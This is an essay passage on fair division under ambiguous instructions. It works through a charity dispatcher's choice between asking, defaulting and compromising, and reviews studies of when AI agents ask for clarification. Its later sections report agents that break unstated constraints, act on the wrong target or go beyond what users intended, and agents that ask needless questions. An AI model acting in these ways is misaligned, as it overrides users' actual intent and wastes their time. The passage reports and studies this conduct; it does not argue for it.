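Every compromise so far has left someone short under some reading, but Bade and Segal-Halevi study a situation where this need not happen. In *Fairness for multi-self agents* (2023), each person has several objectives and may be unable to combine them into a single ranking. They call an allocation unambiguously fair if it is fair according to every objective of every person. An earlier version, *Fair and Efficient Division Among Families* (2018), studies families whose members share the same goods but have different tastes.

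They ask whether such fairness is compatible with efficiency. An allocation is efficient if no other allocation is better by at least one person's objective and no worse by any objective of anyone. They consider both absence of envy and the fair-share guarantee, under which everyone finds their share at least as good as an equal part of every good.

An allocation can be efficient and meet the unambiguous fair-share guarantee for any number of people, apart from exceptional cases. The proof starts by dividing every good equally, which gives everyone exactly a fair share by every objective. The next step is to find the allocation that maximizes the smallest gain for any objective relative to equal division, then the second smallest, and so on. No objective ends up below its starting level, and when no further improvement is possible, the allocation is efficient.

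With two people, this allocation is also free of envy if they like mixtures at least as much as extremes. If you preferred my share to yours by one of your objectives, you would also prefer a half-and-half mixture of the two shares to your own. But that mixture is half of everything, and you already find your share at least as good as that.

With three people, efficiency and absence of envy can conflict. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl divide rice and oil. Ana has one objective that favours rice and another that favours oil. Ben's and Carl's tastes lie between these two but differ from each other. If Ben has more rice and less oil than Ana and does not envy her, then his share is better than hers by her rice-favouring objective, which gives rice more weight than he does. If he has more oil and less rice, his share is better by her oil-favouring objective. So there is no envy between them only if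 their shares are identical. The same goes for Carl, so all three must have the same amounts. But Ben and Carl could then both gain by trading, because their tastes differ, so the allocation isn't efficient. Bade and Segal-Halevi show that efficiency and the fair-share guarantee can both be kept if absence of envy is required only under at least one way of combining each person's objectives.

Ana's objectives resemble readings because both are ways of judging the same allocation, and nobody knows how to merge them. They differ in three ways. First, Ana's objectives are her own and concern only her share, while the readings are interpretations of what the manager wants for everyone. Second, the parties in the theory stay the same under every objective, but they differ between R1 and R2. Third, an equal part of every good is a fair share by all of Ana's objectives, so there is a starting point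 that satisfies them all. No such division exists for R1 to R4, because the parties' largest entitlements under these readings add up to 750 boxes and there are only 600.

The result does help when the unit is fixed but the currency is uncertain. Suppose the manager confirms that she wants equal shares per organisation, but nobody knows whether to measure food by weight, calories or price. The dispatcher can make the shares equal by all three measures by giving each organisation a third of every food. The dispatcher can then look for exchanges that leave no organisation worse off by any measure. If the organisations valued the same foods differently, such exchanges could improve on equal division without anyone choosing a measure.

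### Offering a few allocations instead of one

Sometimes no single compromise does well under every reading, but a set of two or three allocations includes a good one for each. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (Gupta, Moondra and Singh, 2025) calls such a set a portfolio. A single compromise is a portfolio with one member. The paper considers a class of objectives, each of which assigns a cost to every allocation. A portfolio is α-approximate if, for every objective in the class, it contains an allocation whose cost under that objective is at most α times the lowest possible.

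For example, a charity may want to share 16 deliveries fairly among 13 volunteer drivers. One lives next to the depot and needs an hour for each delivery, and the other 12 need four hours each. The total driving time is lowest, at 16 hours, if the nearby driver does everything. The longest shift is as short as possible, at four hours, if she does four deliveries and the others do one each. The best single compromise is for her to do nine. The total is then 37 hours, 2.3 times the lowest possible, and her nine-hour shift is 2.25 times the shortest possible. A portfolio containing the first two schedules would include the best one for either objective.

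*Balancing Notions of Equity* (Gupta, Moondra and Singh, 2023) studies problems of this kind under a class of measures that includes the total time, the longest shift and many measures in between. When *d* workers have unequal speeds, even the best single schedule may be worse than the optimum on some measure by a factor that grows with √*d*. A portfolio of schedules can stay within a factor slightly above four for a large family of these measures, and its size grows only with the logarithm of *d*. But when the aim is to limit how long each job waits to be finished, there is always a single schedule that stays within a factor of four for all the measures considered.

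The number of allocations in the portfolio depends on how people disagree. If they agree on the costs to each group and differ only on how far to favour the worst-off group, the number grows slowly with the number of groups. If they may weight the groups in any way, it can grow exponentially. Gupta and colleagues apply their method to choosing sites for pharmacies in parts of the US where people live far from one. A planner can look at a few maps of possible sites without first choosing a formula for equity.

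The dispatcher can do something similar with shortfalls. A single allocation leaves a worst shortfall of 0.20. She could instead prepare two allocations, 100, 200, 300 for R2 and 185, 230, 185 for the other readings. The worst shortfall is then 0.08, provided that somebody picks the better one for the intended reading. She can therefore show her manager two delivery sheets instead of explaining four readings. If she can't reach the manager, she still has to choose between them herself.

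### When measures of fairness agree

Some disagreements about fairness make no difference. Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026) examine one such case in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*. In a kidney exchange, patients who are incompatible with their willing donors swap donors. When several sets of swaps are possible, a lottery can choose among them. Chang and colleagues ask which lottery gives patients the fairest chances of a transplant.

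One could choose the lottery that makes the lowest patient's probability of being helped as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. One could instead minimise the Gini index of these probabilities, or maximise their product, called Nash welfare. Chang and colleagues prove that all these measures favour the same lottery if every acceptable set of swaps helps the same, largest possible number of patients, and if a technical condition holds on which groups of patients can be helped together. Both conditions hold when every swap involves just two patients and the lottery chooses only among the largest sets of swaps.

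The best lottery then has a property called Lorenz dominance. To compare two lotteries, one lists the probabilities in each from lowest to highest and computes running totals. The first lottery dominates the second if its running total is at least as high at every step and higher at some step. Anyone who prefers a more equal distribution of the same total will prefer the dominant lottery, however strongly they feel about equality.

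Without a fixed total, the measures can lead to different allocations. Suppose either patients 1 and 2 could swap donors or patients 2, 3 and 4 could, but not both. If a lottery selects the three-way swap with probability *x*, patient 1 has a chance of 1 − *x*, patient 2 is certain of a transplant, and patients 3 and 4 each have a chance of *x*. The expected number of transplants is highest when *x* is 1. The first measure and the Gini index are both best at ½. Nash welfare is (1 − *x*) × 1 × *x* × *x*, which is highest at ⅔.

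Chang and colleagues' result does not carry over to R1 to R4, even though the number of boxes is fixed. Their measures all apply to the same list of probabilities, while the four readings differ on what belongs on the list. R1 has three entries, one for each organisation, and R2 has 300, one for each client. People who already agree on the currency and the unit can use the result to show that their remaining differences about inequality don't matter.

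### Nash welfare and the choice of scale

The division that maximizes Nash welfare also doesn't depend on the units used to measure each party's benefit, which may seem to solve the dispatcher's problem. Measuring B's food in kilograms instead of boxes multiplies the product by the same factor for every possible division, so the best division stays the same. This is useful when nobody knows how to compare one party's benefit with another's. A specifier dividing several goods between a hospital and a school doesn't have to decide how many patients treated are worth one pupil taught.

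Maximising the product doesn't help the dispatcher choose between R1 and R2, however. The product of the three organisations' boxes is highest when each gets 200. If she uses boxes per client instead, she divides A's boxes by 50, B's by 100 and C's by 150. That divides the product by 750,000 for every possible delivery, so the answer is still 200 each. The same happens with boxes per poor client. She may believe she has avoided choosing a scale, but she has chosen organisations as the unit. To get R2, she would have to multiply the amounts for all 300 clients, so she would need to settle the unit first.

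The allocation that maximises Nash welfare also depends on the baseline. If the dispatcher counts the boxes already in stock, the product is highest when each organisation ends up with 300, so she would deliver 300 boxes to A, 250 to B and 50 to C. R2 and R4 differ on whether stock counts, and she can't use Nash welfare to choose between them. Chang and colleagues mention another drawback, that the product is zero if any party gets nothing. A plan that leaves out one patient therefore scores the same as a plan that leaves out fifty.

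### Ruling out options without choosing weights

Even if the best allocation depends on the reading, some allocations may be bad under every reading. Suppose the driver suggests 250 boxes for A, 150 for B and 200 for C because A is easy to reach. The shortfalls under R1 to R4 are 0.25, 0.33, 0.40 and 0.40. If A, B and C get 200 boxes each, the shortfalls are 0, 0.33, 0.20 and 0.20. The driver's proposal is no better under any reading and worse under three, so the dispatcher can reject it without weighting the readings.

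The economists Anthony Atkinson and François Bourguignon developed a test of this kind for households with different needs. It requires knowing that a family of four needs more than a single person, but not how much more. It assumes that an extra dollar does more good in a household with less money. It also assumes that, of two households with the same money, the dollar does more good in the needier one, by a margin that shrinks as both get richer.

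The test first compares running totals for the neediest type of household alone, then for the two neediest types together, and so on until it includes everyone. One plan is better than another if it is at least as high at every step. Here are three ways to divide $1,800 between two families of four and two single people:

| Plan | Two families | Two single people |
|---|---|---|
| X | $300, $500 | $400, $600 |
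| Y | $400, $500 | $400, $500 |
| Z | $500, $500 | $350, $450 |

Counting only the families, the running totals are $300 and $800 for X, and $400 and $900 for Y. Counting all four households, they are $300, $700, $1,200 and $1,800 for X, and $400, $800, $1,300 and $1,800 for Y. Y's running total is never lower than X's, so Y is better under every weighting that fits the assumptions.

The test can't rank Y and Z. Z does better for the families, but across all four households, the poorest has $350 under Z and $400 under Y. Someone who thinks families need far more will prefer Z, and someone who thinks they need only slightly more may prefer Y. Such tests shorten the list of candidates but often leave several. They also require an agreed ranking of the recipients by need. A specifier can't use them to find out whether the instruction-giver cared about need at all.

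### Whether a compromise fits anyone's principle

The division of 160, 200 and 240 isn't equal under any of the four readings. It gives A 3.2 boxes per client, B 2 and C 1.6. If the manager had one of R1 to R4 in mind, the dispatcher has certainly departed from it, whereas giving each 200 boxes had a 40 per cent chance of being exactly right. A critic could object that she was told to be fair and chose a division that nobody on the board would call fair.

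One reply is that the compromise follows its own principle for sharing the risk of a misunderstanding. Each organisation gives up a fifth of the most it could claim under any reading. The director of C may believe in R2 and the director of A in R1, yet both could accept this as a way to proceed while they disagree. The dispatcher should explain it in those terms, because if she just announces the numbers, the directors will look for a measure that makes the shares equal and won't find one.

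Some people's principles also combine several considerations. For a board member who wants both organisations and clients to count, a division that falls between R1 and R2 may be closer to the ideal than either. Dividing the stock into parts makes this easier to see, since one can trace each part to a principle that someone holds.

Critics who are unconvinced by these replies can insist on an allocation that is fully right under at least one reading. *Fairness without Regret* (Hutter 2019) describes a way to find one. In its example, a university must choose two of six applicants by a mixture of IQ and grades. It admits Bob and Zac if both count equally, but Amy and Zac if IQ has 35 per cent of the weight. Nobody can say that IQ should have exactly half the weight, so Hutter proposes finding the best choice under each reasonable weighting and then picking the fairest of them, which in the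 example is the pair with one woman and one man. This choice is always the best by some reasonable standard, so the university sacrifices nothing it was clearly committed to.

The dispatcher could adapt this by considering only R1 to R4 and picking the one with the smallest worst shortfall. R1 and R4 tie at 0.33, and R1 has the lower expected shortfall, so she would deliver 200 boxes to each organisation. Insisting on a recognisable principle raises the worst shortfall from 0.20 to 0.33. That may be worthwhile if the directors would accept a simple rule but keep arguing over a compromise.

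The objection is strongest when one reading states what the parties are owed. If the charity has signed a contract promising each organisation 200 boxes, delivering 160 to A is a breach, even though A got 80 per cent. Compromise is also wrong when a reading rests on prejudice, such as giving less to clients of a certain religion, because even a smaller reduction would be unjust. The dispatcher should follow any such contract and discard any prejudiced reading before she balances the others.

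She should also check whether the conflict comes from the options she happens to have. *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez 2024) describes a dispute over a practice in which a donor gives a kidney to the general waiting list and the donor's own incompatible patient gets priority on that list. The practice allowed more transplants overall, but it could harm patients with blood type O who had no donor of their own. Fourteen transplant centres in New England compromised by allowing it only when they could find no direct swap, usually after at least a month's wait. They carried out 17 of the disputed exchanges from early 2001 to the end of 2003, but arranged only five direct swaps in roughly the same period, up to 2004, partly because they had no common database of donors.

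Sönmez and his colleagues then proposed a better way of organising the exchanges. The chief medical officer of the regional organ bank thought it would produce so many more transplants that the disputed practice was no longer necessary. The dispatcher could also avoid choosing between readings if another donor offered her 150 boxes that the manager's note didn't cover. She could then send A 200, B 250 and C 300, and every organisation would have at least as much as it would get under any reading of the note.

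## Deciding whether to ask, use a default or compromise

Donors seldom supply exactly the boxes a dispatcher needs. With only 600, she has to ask, follow a default or compromise. The table compares the drawbacks of each option. Building a rule from many people's answers, as in Pittsburgh, has its own column because it takes much more work than a telephone call.

| Cost | Ask the manager | Build a rule from many people's answers | Follow a default | Compromise |
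|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and attention | Minutes for her and the dispatcher | Hours for each participant | Almost none once someone has written it | Some calculation by the dispatcher |
| Delay | Until she replies | Months | None | None |
| Error | Slips, and answers that follow the wording | Models that miss what participants care about | The whole loss if the reading is wrong | Some loss under most readings |
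| Who bears the error | Whoever the wrong answer disfavours | Often people who didn't take part | The same party every time | Different parties under different readings |
| Room for manipulation | Wording the question | Choosing participants and factors | Drafting the default | Adding or removing readings |
| Explanation | "The manager decided" | Long | One line on the delivery sheet | Hard, as the shares are equal by no measure |
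| Reversal | Another call | More sessions | Easy until people plan around it | Another calculation |

Using a default often saves time for some people but harms others if it is wrong. It spares the manager a call, but if she meant R2, C's clients lose out. A dispatcher who considers only her own time and her manager's will therefore ask too rarely.

### What an answer is worth

If R1 to R4 have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, delivering 200 boxes to each organisation has an expected shortfall of 0.16 and a worst shortfall of 0.33. The compromise of 160, 200 and 240 has a shortfall of 0.20 under every reading. A reliable answer from the manager reduces the shortfall to 0, so it is worth at most 0.16 to a dispatcher who would otherwise follow R1.

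Answers aren't always reliable. Suppose there is a probability *e* that the form of the question makes the manager choose R1 whatever she meant, and that otherwise she answers correctly. When the form determines her answer, the dispatcher does the same thing as without asking, so the question is worth 0.16(1 − *e*), or 0.11 if *e* is 0.3.

A question that pushes the manager towards R2 can make the delivery worse, whereas one biased towards the default only wastes time. Acting on R2 has an expected shortfall of 0.33, so a dispatcher who takes the answer at face value gains 0.16 − 0.33*e* by asking. She does better not to ask if *e* is above 0.48.

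The dispatcher must also subtract the cost of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, gave language models this rule:

net value of a question = expected improvement in the result − cost to the person who answers.

The model asks the question with the highest net value, and acts when no question has a positive net value. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and online shopping, this rule matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. A correct diagnosis earned ten times the reward of a correct guess about an animal, so the model could be justified in asking a patient more questions than a player at the same level of uncertainty.

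To use the rule, the dispatcher needs to express the burden of a call as a shortfall. Her earlier decision not to telephone about shortfalls under 0.05 in effect sets it at 0.05. Asking is then worthwhile if 0.16(1 − *e*) is more than 0.05, or *e* is less than about 0.69. If the answer will govern 26 similar weekly deliveries, she makes one call and gains every week, for a total gain of 0.42 even if *e* is 0.9.

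Waiting for a reply can do more harm than making the call. If a tenth of the food spoils before the manager replies, every organisation will be a tenth short even if the dispatcher divides the rest as the manager intended. Adding the 0.05 for the call to that shortfall of 0.10 gives 0.15, so asking is barely better than delivering 200 boxes to each organisation straight away.

### How the measure of loss can change the ranking

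The shortfall measures how badly the worst-off organisation does but doesn't show which organisation it is. One shortfall of 0.40 also counts as no worse than two of 0.20. The next table adds two measures. The squared shortfall quadruples when the shortfall doubles. The last column shows how many fewer boxes each organisation can expect to get than the manager intended.

| Choice | Expected shortfall | Expected squared shortfall | Expected missing boxes: A, B, C |
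|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.16 | 0.045 | 0, 15, 30 |
| Compromise | 0.20 | 0.040 | 24, 15, 18 |

R1 has the smaller expected shortfall, but the compromise is better if large shortfalls count disproportionately. R1 also has fewer missing boxes in total, 45 compared with 57. The ranking would reverse if a missing box at C mattered more than twice as much as one at A or B.

A dispatcher might give C's losses less weight because C has 250 boxes in stock and A has none, but she would then have partly accepted R4, under which stock should affect the division. Choosing a loss measure can therefore bring back the question about currency that she was trying to avoid. She should check whether her decision changes under a second measure. If it does, she has another reason to ask.

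### How often AI systems ask

An AI system in the dispatcher's position would have to notice that the note has several readings before it could decide whether to ask, use a default or compromise. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory or writing a report from access logs. Each task had a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing. The researchers ran five models in each of four harnesses, the software that passes a model its instructions and carries out its commands. On the incomplete versions, the agents asked for clarification in 26.6 per cent of runs in one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three.

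When the instructions left out the goal, the agents completed only 13.8 per cent of the tasks, compared with 77.0 per cent when the instructions were complete. When the instructions left out the constraints, the agents completed 77.5 per cent, but every completed run broke a constraint from the full instructions, so none succeeded. Huang and colleagues note that agents rarely ask when constraints are unclear.

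An instruction to divide equally is more like one with a missing constraint than one with a missing goal. An agent that doesn't know what to produce gets stuck, but one that hasn't decided how to interpret the instruction can still divide 600 boxes and report that it has finished. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes a close parallel in simulated environments, where researchers removed a sorting rule and, in some failed runs, an agent put an object in the wrong box without asking for the rule. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that coding agents given harmless but incomplete instructions often acted on the wrong target or went beyond what the user intended.

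Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions of real users with Claude Code, a coding agent, and found that it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When Claude Code stopped of its own accord, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases and clarifying a vague or incomplete request in 13 per cent. Claude classified these reasons, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

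Developers can train models to ask more. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that its trained agent asked a question on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95 per cent of all cases, vague and clear. Agents trained by other methods asked about as often but were much less accurate in judging when to ask. In the allocation tasks described earlier, nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's errors came from asking when it should have acted. A model's rate of asking on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of whether it would query the manager's note.

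### Whether the questions help

The benefit of asking varies widely. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), a test on incomplete programming requests, found that interacting with a user improved performance by up to 74 per cent compared with not interacting, although the models had trouble telling incomplete requests from complete ones. Huang and colleagues estimated smaller gains. Nobody answered their agents' questions, so they replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete version. This raised the estimated success rate by about 15 percentage points for unclear goals, 8 for unclear context and 3 for unclear constraints. Those figures reflect both how seldom the agents asked and how much an answer would help.

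An agent that is made to ask may still ask about the wrong thing. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), language models played 44 users, who each gave an agent web tasks in their own words. Only 24 per cent of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting changed its completion score on these requests from 0.434 to 0.421. When the original instruction was complete, the forced question lowered the score on tasks such as booking and ordering from 0.583 to 0.472, because the simulated users replied with new constraints. A manager who hadn't thought about storerooms might also invent a condition about them if the dispatcher asked.

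Agents can also fail by asking too much or too little. *LHAW* (2026) used a language model to classify the questions that agents asked during long tasks. In trials where agents asked questions, it labelled GPT-5.2's excessive in 38 per cent and the Gemini models' insufficient in 31 per cent. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that agents' performance on programming tasks often levelled off or fell as they asked more questions. It recommends questions that affect the result and that the user can answer. A manager who has never seen the stock figures, for example, cannot answer "Do you want R4?"

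Agents do best when they compare the value of asking with the value of acting without asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested such an agent on cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. The agent satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked.

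None of these studies tested an instruction to divide something equally. The fair-division studies by Han and colleagues and by Hosseini and Khanna examined how models judge and make divisions, not when they ask. The studies of asking mostly use simulated users who hold the complete instruction, so there is a right answer to recover. These users resemble a manager with an unstated intent, but not a manager with no intent or a board whose members disagree. Asking is therefore likely to help less with many fairness instructions.

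### How people respond to being asked

People seem to accept questions that save them work. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes a study in which 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant. Those whose assistant was trained to collaborate over several turns spent 10.4 per cent less time than those with the untrained model, and 15.6 per cent less than those with a model that was only told to be proactive, which often asked unnecessary questions.

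There is less evidence about how many questions people will answer. The simulations by M R and colleagues included impatient users, who answered about two thirds of the questions on average, but the researchers chose that figure themselves. A specifier has to either guess the number or record when people stop replying.

Answering questions can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or buying a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before they saw the assistant's recommendation, and half saw it immediately. Language models had written the recommendations in advance, and two of the three that each person saw broke a requirement stated on the same screen.

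People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. But they spent less time reading each recommendation than the others did (55 seconds against 81) and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged (52 per cent against 39 per cent). They were also more likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision that a question had covered (60 per cent) than elsewhere (43 per cent). For example, someone who had just said they would install the lock themselves might overlook that it would arrive a week too late.

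The dispatcher's manager could make the same mistake. If she says she wants to count clients, she may not notice that the delivery sheet uses last year's client numbers. The dispatcher should therefore show her the final figures and where they came from, even if her answer was clear.

### Acting first and inviting correction

The dispatcher can also use the default to load the van and let the manager object. In a question-answering test, the agent built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues often calculated that asking had no advantage when the user could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards.

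Suppose that, with probability *d*, the manager notices and corrects a wrong delivery sheet before the van leaves. Inviting correction then leaves an expected shortfall of 0.16(1 − *d*). Asking leaves an expected shortfall of 0.16*e*, and the call adds 0.05. If *e* is 0.3, the total for asking is 0.098, and inviting correction does equally well when *d* is about 0.39.

In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had not answered questions named the fault in 38 per cent of faulty recommendations, which is almost exactly that break-even point. The manager may do better if the sheet prints the alternative next to the planned delivery, but she may also never open it. The dispatcher should check that the manager reads the sheets before treating silence as agreement.

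### A procedure

These steps assume that the dispatcher has listed the readings and followed any law or contract that settles the matter.

1. **Act if the readings agree.** Work out the allocation under each one. If no shortfall exceeds the charity's threshold, here 0.05, load the van.
2. **Ask if the decision is large and hard to reverse, and the instruction-giver can reply in time.** A rule that will govern many deliveries counts as large even if each delivery is small. Show the result of every reading, and check that the answer doesn't depend on which comes first.
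3. **Bring in the people affected if they hold different readings.** A few vignettes may reveal the disagreement. A year of sessions makes sense only for a rule that will last much longer. Decide beforehand whether their answers will advise the instruction-giver or bind her.
4. **Compromise if the guarantee is good enough.** Set the tolerance before calculating. With a tolerance of 0.25, the dispatcher can use the compromise of 160, 200 and 240, but with a tolerance of 0.15 she can't.
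5. **Otherwise follow the recorded default and invite correction.** Put the reading and the main alternative on the delivery sheet, and say who can change it.

The fourth step prioritizes avoiding a bad result over doing well on average. R1 has a lower expected shortfall than the compromise, even when the compromise is within the tolerance. A charity that trusts its weights and can make up for a mistake the following week may reasonably skip this step, but one distributing a single grant has more reason to keep it because it can't make up the loss later.

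An AI system needs the procedure in its instructions, since there is little evidence that it will ask what "equally" means unprompted. The charity could require it to print the deliveries under each listed reading and to ask whenever the largest shortfall exceeds the threshold. Staff can then check the figures, which is easier than judging whether the system was uncertain enough to ask.

### A delivery that combines all three strategies

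Suppose it is Thursday and the manager is travelling until noon on Friday. Her note will govern weekly deliveries for the next six months. The director of A wants equal amounts per organisation, and the director of C wants equal amounts per client.

The readings differ by up to 0.50, and the answer will affect 26 deliveries, so the dispatcher sends her manager a message with the four possible divisions. While she waits for a reply, she delivers the 450 boxes that fit every reading (100, 200 and 150) on Thursday and keeps 150 back.

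Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, used a mathematical model to study when several AI agents should put questions to one busy person they share. They count separately the burden of interrupting her, of her time to answer and of waiting. An agent with other work to do can gain by asking early, because the answer may arrive while it works. It can also keep searching its records and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In 864 simulated cases, the overall burden was on average 18 to 31 per cent lower under their policy for coordinating the agents than under three standard rules for when to ask.

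The dispatcher can search old emails in the meantime, but each failure makes the next search less promising. Wang and colleagues write *p* for the probability that the records contain the answer and *α* for the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

*pα*(1 − *α*)ᵏ / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)ᵏ).

If *p* is 0.5 and *α* is 0.6, the first search has a 30 per cent chance of success. The chance for the next search falls to 17 per cent after one failure and 8 per cent after two, at which point she can reasonably stop and leave the question with her manager.

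If the manager replies by noon on Friday, the dispatcher sends the last 150 boxes where the manager's reading requires. If the manager doesn't reply, the dispatcher's choice depends on the charity's tolerance. If it is 0.25, she sends 60 more boxes to A and 90 to C, which completes the compromise of 160, 200 and 240. If it is 0.15, she follows the default and sends 100 more to A and 50 to C. Before the next few deliveries, the dispatcher asks the directors and some clients about the size case and passes their answers to the manager.

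Now suppose that the manager meant R2 all along. Each part of the plan can fail in its own way:

- **The question:** The message listed 200, 200, 200 first, and the manager replied "yes, equal" from the train. C is 100 boxes short. The signs are a reply within seconds, and a different answer the following week when the table opens with boxes per client.
- **The default:** C is again 100 boxes short, but this time nobody has confirmed the reading. The signs are repeated overrides in the same direction, or complaints that always come from C. If nobody reads the sheet there will be no sign at all, so the dispatcher should telephone once in the first month.
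- **The compromise:** C is 60 boxes short, and A has 60 more than the manager intended. The sign is that she looks at the sheet and can't tell what rule produced it. Another is that directors start to propose new readings once they have seen the figures.
- **The partial delivery:** The manager replies late, and A, which had nothing in stock, runs out before the second van arrives. The dispatcher should set a deadline for the reply and send the remaining boxes when it passes.
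- **The consultation:** Each director supports a reading that gives their own organisation the most boxes, which is R1 or R3 for A, R3 or R4 for B, and R2 for C. Their answers then show what they want rather than what they think fair. The dispatcher can ask them about P and Q instead, without saying which of the two has figures like their own.
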